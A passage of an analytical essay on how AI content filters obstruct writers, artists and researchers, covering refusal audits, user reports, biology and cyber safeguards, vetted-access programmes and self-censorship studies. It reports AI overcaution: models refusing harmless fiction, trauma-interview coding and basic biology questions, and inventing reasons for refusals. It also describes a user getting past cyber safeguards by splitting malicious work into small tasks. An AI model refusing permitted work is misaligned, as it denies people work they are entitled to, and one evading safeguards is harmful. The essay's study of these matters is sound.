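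A few refused prompts do not establish a rate, but they show that a system can score near-perfectly on benchmarks and still make errors in ordinary work. Refusals can be far more common with real research material. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models refused an average of 44% of requests to analyse interviews with survivors of gun violence. None of these tests measures the refusal rate for new violent fiction, which is what the novelist with the bayonet scene would most want to know.

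### Deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube

On hosting platforms, researchers can study real users' posts. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) describes a Future of Free Speech study of comments deleted from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in those countries. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the platform and country. The highest figure was for Facebook in Germany, where a 2017 law set large fines for platforms that failed to remove illegal content promptly.

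Mchangama suggests that platforms were deleting too much to avoid those fines. But a legal comment can still break a platform's rules. Criminal law prohibits only a narrow range of speech, while platforms also prohibit things such as spam and many kinds of abuse that no court would punish. For example, a thousand advertisements for sunglasses under a baking video may all be legal and still be correctly deleted. To count wrongful deletions, researchers would have to check each comment against the rules that applied to it.

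They would also need to know who deleted it. The platform, the page owner or the commenter could have done so, and the study could not distinguish between them. Mchangama points out that Meta found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024 before any user reported it. That figure covers only what Meta itself removed as hate speech, so it does not show what share of the deleted comments page owners removed.

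A stronger sign of excessive deletion is that more than 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate. According to Mchangama, these often broke neither the law nor the platforms' standards. If platforms deleted many of them, that would be a real restriction on political debate. But page owners may have deleted them instead, in which case they are more responsible than the platforms' filters or German law.

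### From test scores to real use

A test's overall refusal rate depends on its mix of prompts. Suppose that a filter blocks 20% of requests for violent fiction and 0.1% of everything else (invented figures). The same filter then produces very different rates:

| Who sends the requests | Share that is violent fiction | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors looking for errors | 50% | about 10% |
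| All users | 1% | about 0.3% |
| A war novelist | 80% | about 16% |

None of these rates is wrong, but the 0.3% would badly mislead the novelist, and the auditors' 10% does not describe what most users encounter. In the audits described here, the auditors chose prompts to cover particular subjects, not to represent what people ask.

Most of these audits also used an API, which lets software send requests directly to a model, without the instructions, classifiers and account history that the consumer product may add. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud services' optional content filters, so its figures cover only refusals by the models. Dai and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's behaviour by combining results from OpenAI's models and its endpoint. The Future of Free Speech entered 12 prompts per model by hand in the ordinary chatbots and found no significant difference, but with so few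 prompts, a gap of ten percentage points would change only about one answer per model.

Results also go out of date quickly. The restricted-books test appeared in August 2026 but included GPT-4o, a model from 2024. And a provider can change a filter without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

Programs usually send the prompts in an audit, so a blocked prompt does not show that anyone was deterred. The audits count refusals rather than warnings or bans, although in Schauer's theory losing an account is a much stronger deterrent. A low refusal rate also does not rule out a chilling effect. Anthropic's model accepted none of the think tank's requests for Facebook posts in February 2024, and its successor accepted 58% in 2025. A campaigner who gave up after a refusal in 2024 may never have tried again, and a test of the newer model would not show this.

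## What writers and artists report

An audit can show that a filter blocks a harmless prompt, but to learn how users react, researchers have to ask them or read what they write. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums covering six tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot) for words such as "censor", "filter" and "refuse". From 5,185 matching posts, they kept 1,123, with 33,465 comments, that discussed moderation in general or described it interrupting creative work. They then closely read a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments.

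### Complaints and praise on Reddit

The table lists the main experiences users described. The middle column gives the number of tools, not people, so it does not show how common each experience was.

| Experience | Tools (of six) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stopped malicious requests | 6 | Pornography, scams and hate speech |
| Users welcomed this | 3 | Relief that ChatGPT blocks faked evidence of adultery |
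| The filter blocked harmless requests | 5 | A kitchen picture with a "cutting board" |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 | Batman and Catwoman could not marry, but Nightwing and Starfire could |
| It ignored the creative context | 6 | A Halloween picture with blood |
| Users got poor explanations | 5 | A refusal to script a video with hypnosis and finger snaps, as too dangerous |
| Appeals failed or took too long | 3 | A five-month wait to recover an account |

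Many of the mistakes involved ambiguous words or sensitive subjects. One ChatGPT user could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait. A Gemini user who wanted a picture of a mother and child got a result only after removing the child from the request.

Fiction writers had a different complaint. Their stories did contain violence, but they thought the rule should not apply to fiction. One pointed out that a medieval tale will probably include fighting. Others said the tools blocked material that network television or books for young teenagers would allow. Some users got a tamer version of the scene they wanted. In one user's fight scenes, the hero recovered at once from every setback and became a role model to everyone. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how developers train the models, not to moderation. The result resembles the tamer speech in Penney's theory, except that the tool,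 rather than the writer, softened the scene.

The researchers conclude that the filters generally stop malicious requests. But they infer this from examples that users chose to post on Reddit, and someone who had used a chatbot to write a convincing scam would have good reason not to post about it.

Appeals did little to reassure users. The user who waited five months had lost the account over what they called "innocent mistakes". A Midjourney user who appealed a blocked prompt got an automated reply saying the prompt probably broke the rules. Another, who had often had harmless prompts blocked by Midjourney, had stopped contacting support because it "takes time and effort every time".

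### Accounts of giving up

Most of these complaints describe obstruction. A user who rewrites a message ten times to find the offending word wastes time and uses up part of a message limit, but has not given up the idea.

The former user of ChatGPT's image generator who feared "arbitrary warnings" reported having received too many "for nothing". The user would then think of something to try, worry about another warning and end up "just not trying anything", and eventually abandoned the tool.

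Either of the main theories could explain this. Under Schauer's theory, the user would have feared losing the account. Another user of the same generator believed that each rejected prompt added to a hidden "ban" counter. Under Penney's, repeated personal warnings could have made the user cautious even without a penalty. The comment does not show which explanation is right, or whether the user made the pictures some other way.

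### Who posts and who doesn't

Nobody can calculate from these posts what share of users have given up. People with a grievance have more reason to post than people whose stories came out fine, and the search terms favoured posts about problems. But people who stop using a tool are unlikely to join a forum about it. The sample can therefore exaggerate how often filters annoy people and miss most of the people they deter.

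The sample is also uneven. Only one post and three comments came from Perplexity's forum, so a finding that covers "all six tools" may rest on very little evidence for Perplexity.

Creative use is far more common than complaints about it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. This total can't be used to calculate a complaint rate for Reddit, because the conversations came from volunteers who used ChatGPT through a separate website. The study also found that a small group of very heavy users produced much of the fiction. If such users also post most of the complaints, a forum could overstate how many people have problems but still accurately describe the problems committed writers have.

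Forums also have their own rules and norms. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit communities about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. Sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships. The study suggests that some forums prohibit explicit material and that users may censor themselves in public. For the same reasons, a writer might not post on Reddit about ChatGPT refusing to help with an erotic story.

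Counting the artists who avoid AI would not show how many are deterred by content filters, since many avoid it for other reasons, such as rejecting image generators on principle. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists, who saw a conflict between the relationships central to their art and the way companies develop AI.

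### How users guess at hidden rules

When a tool does not explain a decision, users invent explanations. Researchers call these folk theories, which are shared beliefs about how a system works, based on people's own experience. Users in the Reddit study suspected secret lists of banned words, random errors and developers' personal bias. One user thought ChatGPT treated people according to their past behaviour, because it often refused friends who "constantly try to break it" but allowed 95% of the user's own attempts.

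Some of these guesses are reasonable. Anthropic says it may make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its policies, so an account's history can matter at at least one company. Users have few ways to test a guess, though. They can ask the chatbot why it refused, but Gao and colleagues found that the answers often made no sense, and one user observed that ChatGPT cannot identify what triggered the policy and makes up a reason.

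The same problem appears in *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A user asked ChatGPT about the company's plans for adult content and was told that the company would never allow explicit material again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that it would.

Changes in a chatbot's behavior over time also confuse users. *Technically Love* (2026) studied Reddit posts about romance with chatbots and found that users often blamed shorter or shallower replies on stricter censorship or a new model. One user noticed that a character was behaving differently but could not tell whether the company had changed a rule, and asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?"

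In the threshold model, folk theories affect a writer's estimate of the risk. A novelist who believes that the word "blood" counts toward a ban may remove it from every chapter, including those the filter would have allowed. The forum studies record such beliefs but don't measure how accurate they are or how much writing they change.

### Comedians and artists in workshops

In August 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a workshop for ten comedians at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, followed by online sessions with ten more. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience.

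Several participants said the chatbots refused sexual, dark or offensive jokes. One who wrote dark material said the chatbot "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide" and stopped helping. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while a third got a monologue from the perspective of a white man.

The comedians also objected that the filter acted as an "initial editor", removing material before they could judge it. They normally write freely and cut whatever is offensive or weak later. This objection is stronger for drafting tools than for social networks, because a joke still being drafted has no audience it could offend.

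All the participants already used AI in their work, and the researchers had predicted complaints about censorship and asked about moderation. The discussions are therefore useful for understanding the complaints but not for estimating how many comedians share them. Apart from the filters, many comedians found the jokes bland, and their average rating of the chatbots' support for creativity was 54.6 out of 100, where 50 is mediocre. The models are also three years old, so the workshops are better evidence of what comedians want from a writing tool than of what current chatbots refuse.

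For a later, longer study, *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to the language model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in early 2024, and held discussions with them over five weeks. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19%. Participants reported more trouble with pictures of women than of men, and also reported trouble with images critical of the police. Accepted prompts could still produce unwanted results. DALL-E 3 added butterflies to one artist's picture of a tornado, which the artist took as an insistence on hope.

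The 19% rejection rate is not typical for artists, because most participants seemed mainly interested in testing or breaking the models, and one person submitted about a third of all the prompts. Many prompts were repeats, so the 401 rejections probably represent fewer distinct ideas. Some participants found the tools useful for reference pictures, sketches for clients, polishing prose and job applications.

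One artist's change of project resembles the conformity that Penney's theory predicts. GPT-4 gave him old-fashioned romantic verse when he wanted homoerotic poetry, and refused when he asked for something more explicit. After weeks of such problems he decided that the model was "made for work", stopped struggling with it and used it to create a pitch for a fictional queer technology company, which it handled well. But he chose the new project partly to explore how differently the model handled the two subjects, and nothing suggests that he gave up erotic art outside the study.

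Recent studies of role-play have found similar complaints. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes user tests in which OpenAI's filters disrupted combat scenes for some players. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), young users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, said its filters blocked harmless fantasy and creative play. Some asked for more violence or gore. The company may have meant to block some of those scenes because these users are young, so their frustration is weaker evidence of a filtering mistake than an adult novelist's would be.

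Looser filters would not suit everyone. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that Reddit users complained much more often about too little sexual content than about too much, but a few had encountered sexual content they did not want, including a scene of coercion that one user warned others not to read. A setting that each adult controls could help both groups, as one of the comedians suggested in 2023.

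There is little research on novelists in particular. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested whether deliberate refusals could make 22 creative writers reflect on their reliance on AI. It did not examine how existing filters had affected their books.

### Creators on social networks and story sites

Creators on hosting platforms have to attract an audience and rank well, as well as get past a filter. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (Williams, 2023) examined 11 accounts, each with more than 10,000 followers. Several creators saw their views fall and blamed a "glitch". Some commenters said they were holding back their own videos until the problem passed, a temporary form of self-censorship. After spending a month working out what the system rewarded, one comedian planned to start again and "figure out what TikTok wants to see".

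Williams also describes creators replacing words they expect TikTok to penalise. Viewers still get the message, but in language the creator would not otherwise have chosen.

This is weak evidence that moderation caused the changes. Williams searched for videos tagged with the supposed glitch, so creators with steady audiences were less likely to appear. Views can also fall because of a new ranking formula or weaker videos, and an outsider cannot tell these causes from a shadowban. Williams reports that some exhausted creators stopped posting, but the one she quotes said she had grown up and her page no longer reflected who she was, so moderation may have had little to do with why she left.

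When Wattpad, a site where people publish stories in instalments, rewrote its content guidelines in August 2026, writers reacted before seeing the new rules enforced. Keisha D (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, reports that the reaction began overnight and describes a rush to AO3, a fan-fiction archive. This strongly suggests fear, but not necessarily lost expression, because a story that moves to AO3 remains available. Its author may still lose the readers and comments the story had gathered on Wattpad.

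### Current rules on adult and violent fiction

OpenAI's written rules are more permissive about mature fiction than many complaints suggest. The 2025 Model Spec classed erotica with gore as sensitive content that a model may produce in an appropriate context. Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, contrasts this with sexual content involving minors, which the Spec prohibits outright.

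ChatGPT has been stricter in practice. In October 2025, Altman promised erotica for verified adults, calling it "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI delayed the feature twice. In March 2026, it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026, the feature still had no release date, and ChatGPT still applied its existing limits to requests for erotica (the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

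Other providers have different rules. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with xAI's Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode and looser limits, so a romance novelist whom ChatGPT refuses may be able to write the scene with another chatbot. Film-makers have fewer options, because commercial video generators such as Runway and Veo block nudity and sexual acts. *World Simulator* (2026) made that restriction the subject of an art project, so in this case a filter prompted new work as well as preventing some.

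The rules for violent fiction increasingly depend on the user's age. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on violence and graphic content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would give users the under-18 version if it could not confidently confirm their age, and would let adults prove theirs. Under that policy, ChatGPT could refuse to help an adult war novelist with a bayonet scene because the system had misclassified her as a teenager.

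In July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT also began declining to write in the exact style of famous authors, according to *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026). When asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, it offered an original piece about "small-town dread" instead. The restriction covers dead authors as well as living ones, according to *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026). Keverenge describes the update as quiet, so many parody writers probably discovered it only when ChatGPT refused their requests.

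## How filters affect academic research

Researchers have less freedom than novelists to soften violent material, because changing a witness's account falsifies the evidence. Historians and social scientists have to analyse violent or sexual material as they find it, and biologists and security specialists study dangers in order to prevent them. A filter that reacts to the subject of a request can therefore obstruct much of a field's ordinary work.

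### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* measured this obstruction in a project on gun violence. An anthropologist had interviewed 21 Black men between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma centre in the Washington, DC, area admitted them with violent injuries. The roughly hour-long interviews covered earlier trauma, neighbourhood violence, feelings about retaliation, and risky sex.

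Social scientists usually "code" such interviews, which means labelling passages with the themes they contain, such as masculinity or substance use. Three people coded these interviews in about 35 hours and settled on 11 main themes. The researchers then gave the transcripts to two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the confidential interviews never left the university's servers. The researchers split the transcripts into passages of about a paragraph, except in some runs of the smaller model, and asked for the themes. They ran 118 experiments, varying the wording of the request, the role they assigned to the model and how they divided the text.

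The models refused an average of 44% of requests per experiment, but the rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

The models most often refused the men's descriptions of being shot as too graphic. In some answers they declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", and in others to "sexualize or objectify" the survivors. The researchers had explained that they were studying survivors' experiences and wanted only a list of themes. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, although the original interviews were meant in part to explore sexual risk.

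The researchers also report that swearing and African American English, and above all a racial slur that the men used without hostility, "almost guaranteed refusal". They conclude that the models are biased against the dialect. That may be right, but a model that reacted only to the slur could produce much the same pattern. Rewriting the same passages in standard English and comparing the refusal rates would separate the two explanations.

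The researchers call the result "narrative erasure" and report that the models ignored up to 65% of some men's experiences. But whole themes did not necessarily disappear. Each model's best experiment matched all 11 human-identified themes. The average experiment matched 71% of them, and experiments with more refusals did not match noticeably fewer.

Repetition probably explains much of this. If a theme comes up in ten passages and each has an independent 44% chance of refusal, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.03%, compared with 44% for a theme that comes up only once. But refusals also depend on the subject. If the theme raises each passage's chance of refusal to 90%, the chance of losing all ten is about 35%. An experience is therefore much more likely to be lost if only one man described it or if its graphic content makes refusals more likely.

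The test for a match was also lenient. The two best experiments produced 2,997 and 6,968 labels, and a program counted a human theme as found if any one of them was close enough in meaning. When the researchers condensed the labels to a few dozen, only 36% of the human themes still had a match.

An analyst with a complete list of themes would still need to know who said what and how often. If the models skip the most graphic passages, the violence will look milder than it was.

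The 44% figure does not predict how often ChatGPT or Claude would refuse the same transcripts. The two Llama models are small, date from 2024, and ran without any company's separate classifiers, so the refusals came from the models' own training. Larger models can also refuse material that researchers in other fields use. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT-5 in September 2025, it refused to repeat the Wikipedia article "History of abortion", and a historian using it then might have had the same problem. Moderation tools pose a related problem for researchers who study hate speech. Proebsting and colleagues found that these tools tended to mistake acceptable texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

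### Routine questions in biology

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick complain that leading models often refuse mundane questions on biosecurity grounds. They write that in a single week, Claude Opus refused to explain DNA structure or a basic genetics term but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A biologist who gets such inconsistent answers can't easily learn which questions are allowed.

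In September 2026, the two compared Claude Opus 5.5 with four leading open-weight models. Quick, an expert in the subject, asked each for a short report on published research about a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis that uses a soap-like compound. Claude refused. Beside the refusal, the two wrote, "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" The other four models answered, and Quick graded their reports.

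| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | refused | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | no such setting |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |

Open-weight models earned the two highest grades, at a setting the scientists did not try with Claude. At equal effort, Opus 5 tied for first place, but its report cost $2.15, while DeepSeek's best one cost five cents.

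The comparison uses a single prompt, written and graded by the same person, so it can't establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists. Still, at least one harmless literature question triggered the safeguards. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 5 would probably have answered instead, because flagged requests to Opus 5.5 fall back to it.

Other users had similar experiences with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic greatly reduced how often everyday health and educational questions went to a weaker model, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

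### What the 5% figure leaves out

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure refers to visible fallbacks.

Even if fewer than 5% of all sessions include a fallback, researchers in one discipline can be interrupted constantly. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, every one of theirs could include a fallback without pushing the overall rate to 5%. If they accounted for 10%, nearly half of theirs could. Anthropic has not said what their share is, but it blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so a biologist who used Fable 5 for work must have triggered the safeguards constantly.

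The figure also counts sessions rather than interruptions or people, so one fallback during a long task counts the same as twenty. When a biologist gives up on Fable 5, the average falls because it no longer includes their sessions, and the filter looks less intrusive.

Security specialists face a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that improvement came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sends penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, to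 a less capable model, so professional testers may have noticed little of the improvement.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, accepted the visible safeguards, calling them frustrating but "intellectually consistent". It mainly criticized a separate restriction on AI research that Anthropic had at first applied without notifying users.

### The case for caution

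Anthropic's strongest argument for a broad filter is that legitimate and dangerous biology research can look the same. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

The company could have delayed Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Instead, it released the model with biology almost entirely blocked, so people in other fields could use it at once. Biologists would not have had Fable 5 under either plan, so the broad filter left them little worse off than a delay would have, but this defence weakens the longer the restriction lasts.

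Anthropic had aimed to block much less a year earlier. In 2025, co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that the company was not trying to block every misuse that could cause deaths, only "the most pernicious" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Its models have become far more capable since then, which is a reason for more caution but does not by itself justify blocking elementary questions.

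In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) cite a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two or three years. They worried most about AI helping less-skilled people and states.

The most concrete evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could also be used for harm. Two involved work that could make viruses more dangerous. In each case, users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions or hidden what they were doing. Anthropic banned the accounts but called the people involved working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. Andrew Weber of the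 Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report in advance, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, CNN) describes these as efforts with potentially concerning activity. Anthropic described them more mildly, calling most of them ordinary civilian science and saying that some had notable potential for misuse. Because the search covered only these institutions, the number doesn't measure how common dangerous requests are among scientists in general.

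The five cases support some safeguards better than others. Anthropic says its biology classifier is mainly meant to keep novices from learning to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The people in the report were not novices, and in the two cases about toxins and venoms the classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had not designed it to. Blocking that work would also have blocked much legitimate drug research. Anthropic concluded that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

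In a cybersecurity case from the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten of one user's openly malicious requests, but refused less reliably when the user divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A filter that judges one request at a time can block a student's clumsily worded question while missing an attack that is split across many requests.

### Work blocked, work moved and questions never asked

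Researchers can sometimes continue their work after a filter blocks a request. The gun-violence team had human coders, so the refusals prevented only the automated version of its analysis. A smaller team that couldn't afford 35 hours of coding might have had to leave the passages out of its analysis.

Some blocked work moves to another model. Constantinides and Quick recommend that researchers in areas Anthropic considers risky have a backup model ready. Users whose activity looks suspicious also switch models. In one of Anthropic's five cases, a platform serving dozens of life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but its operator returned within days.

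How much a scientist loses to a filter depends on what other models are available. If an open-weight model answers a question as well as Claude would, the scientist loses little more than time. The filter also withholds little from an attacker, who can use the same model, and Anthropic can no longer see what either of them is doing. If the restricted model is far ahead, the scientist loses more and the filter protects more. Anthropic judged that a researcher working on bird flu got mostly clerical help after its safeguards pushed the researcher onto its weakest models. Honest biologists can lose a lot in the same way. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users, and Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets in laboratory tests, where 10–15% is typical.

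Confidential data makes it harder to switch tools after a refusal. The gun-violence researchers kept their transcripts on university servers, so they could not simply paste a refused passage into another chatbot.

Refusal counts miss the questions that researchers never ask. Constantinides and Quick kept asking, but a doctoral student who reads their account might avoid virology altogether. Vaguer wording is not a reliable sign of a chilling effect, because an honest scientist trying to avoid a false alarm might use it, but so might someone trying to hide a dangerous purpose. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, and Anthropic treated this as a warning sign.

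Programmes that give approved researchers looser filters could help detect questions that researchers avoid asking under strict ones. A provider could compare the same researchers' requests before and after approval, counting only those the old filter would have allowed. If these increased, the researchers had probably been holding back. But they might just be using a better model more often, so the provider would need a comparison group that received the same model with the strict filter.

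### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access means a provider checks who someone is and then relaxes the filters for them. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for this approach in biology because people can evade keyword filters, and compares it to the identity checks that banks run on customers. In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users after manually reviewing whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected information well.

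Anthropic now has two larger programmes. The Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026, has three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The programme is available only on paid plans, and Anthropic says that nobody needs it for everyday secure programming. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, lets professionals use its most capable models with safeguards suited to research. In September 2026 this programme had only just enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it planned to expand access in the US and abroad.

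OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

These conditions favour people at large, well-connected institutions. A security student on a free account cannot join Anthropic's cyber programme, and a biologist at a small college without an OpenAI contract does not qualify for OpenAI's programme. Anthropic has a separate plan for scientists, but only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can open it. The group's other members can then join, but in August 2026 Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists on that plan to its Opus-class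 models.

Checking credentials would not have settled the cases in Anthropic's September report, because the people involved were real scientists, and at least one worked at a credible institution. A provider therefore also has to judge the institution and its government. Strict rules about countries would block some dangerous projects, but they would also block the ordinary civilian science that made up most of what Anthropic found in its 30-day search.

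Anthropic argues that safe access also requires keeping enough data to identify misuse. Researchers with vetted access can ask more questions, but they know that the company may review them. In Penney's theory, observation strengthens a chilling effect, so some approved researchers could still avoid the most sensitive questions.

The programmes also cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences. A sociologist with transcripts about shootings has no such programme to apply to, and no provider could grant an exemption for a model that runs on a university's own server. Someone with the skills can modify an open-weight model so that it rarely refuses, but the researchers would then have to check whether the change also worsened its analysis.

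## Experiments and behavioural data on self-censorship

Researchers cannot directly observe what people would have written without a filter, so they have to estimate how much it makes people hold back. They can follow people before and after an event, compare them with similar people whom the event did not affect, or decide at random who sees a warning. Most studies of this kind concern surveillance, legal notices and social networks, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

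### What people expect they would do

The simplest way to study self-censorship is to ask people about it. In March 2014, Penney asked 1,212 internet users, recruited through a crowdsourcing service, how several hypothetical events would affect what they did online. The events included receiving a legal notice about something they had posted and the passage of a vague law that made it a crime to harass or intimidate people online.

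| Event | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | Less likely to share their own creations | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% |
| A friend receives a legal notice | not given | not given | 76% |
| Vague law | 39% | 34% | 69% |
| Surveillance by an internet company | not given | not given | 61% |

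The middle column matters most for writers and artists because it covers work that people make themselves, such as photos, songs and blog posts. Just over half of the respondents expected the vague law to have no effect on sharing such work.

Far more people expected the law to make them careful than to make them speak less. If they were right, counting posts alone would miss much of the effect. The friend's notice also made people cautious, although nobody had threatened them. A novelist who reads about another writer's ban on Reddit is in a similar position.

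Only 34% of respondents said they would challenge a legal notice they believed was mistaken. Among the others, 81% gave the cost of a challenge as a reason. But 15% said a notice would make them likely to post the disputed material again, which looks like reactance.

The percentages are probably too high, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and tend to answer cautiously when a question describes a threat. The ranking is more trustworthy, because the same people judged the different events and any general tendency to exaggerate should affect all their answers.

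### Twitter accounts after a copyright notice

A study of real legal notices found a similar pattern. Under US copyright law, a rights holder can send a platform a notice asking it to take down copied material, and software now sends many of these notices automatically. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received such a notice. On average, the accounts tweeted less after the notice, and their daily output, which had been rising, began to decline.

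The study has no comparison group, which is a serious weakness. The more someone tweets, the more likely they are to post something that a copyright bot detects, so notices will tend to arrive during busy spells. Tweeting would fall after those spells even if the notices deterred no one. The rising trend before the notices fits this explanation as well as it fits a chilling effect.

Penney, who worked on the study, said in an interview with Lumen, a database of takedown notices, that the accounts received their notices in January and February 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic changed people's habits soon afterwards, which may also have affected the results. In a preliminary 2020 version, Matias and colleagues announced a follow-up with a matched comparison group, but the 2023 version describes the same accounts and the same before-and-after analysis.

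Some of the missing tweets may also have contained copied films or music, and dropping those is the compliance the notices were meant to produce. The study is still useful because it measured what people did after real automated enforcement. But a chatbot's refusal carries no threat of a lawsuit, so even a reliable estimate from these accounts would probably overstate the refusal's effect.

### Randomly assigned reminders of surveillance

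In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more cautious when reminded that companies and governments collect their data. They assigned participants at random, which avoids the problem of busy spells. The 827 participants were representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and believed they were taking part in a study of online news.

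Over six weeks in 2023, each participant received 19 notifications, each with a short news article about a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both the notification and the article would mention data surveillance. Otherwise, they covered the same topic without mentioning it. For example, one article without surveillance content covered a new abortion ban in some US states. The surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how the data might be used.

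Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic. They also said whether they were comfortable searching for sensitive information about it and, if so, pasted in a result. For some topics, they were asked an optional personal question, such as whether they had received a Covid vaccine.

The main analysis compared each person's answers after surveillance articles with their answers after ordinary ones. Surveillance articles lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points. They also cut the odds of being comfortable with a search by 13% and the odds of answering the personal question by 23%. If someone would otherwise be comfortable with a search half the time, a 13% cut in the odds lowers that to about 47%. The effects are small, but random assignment makes it likely that the articles caused them.

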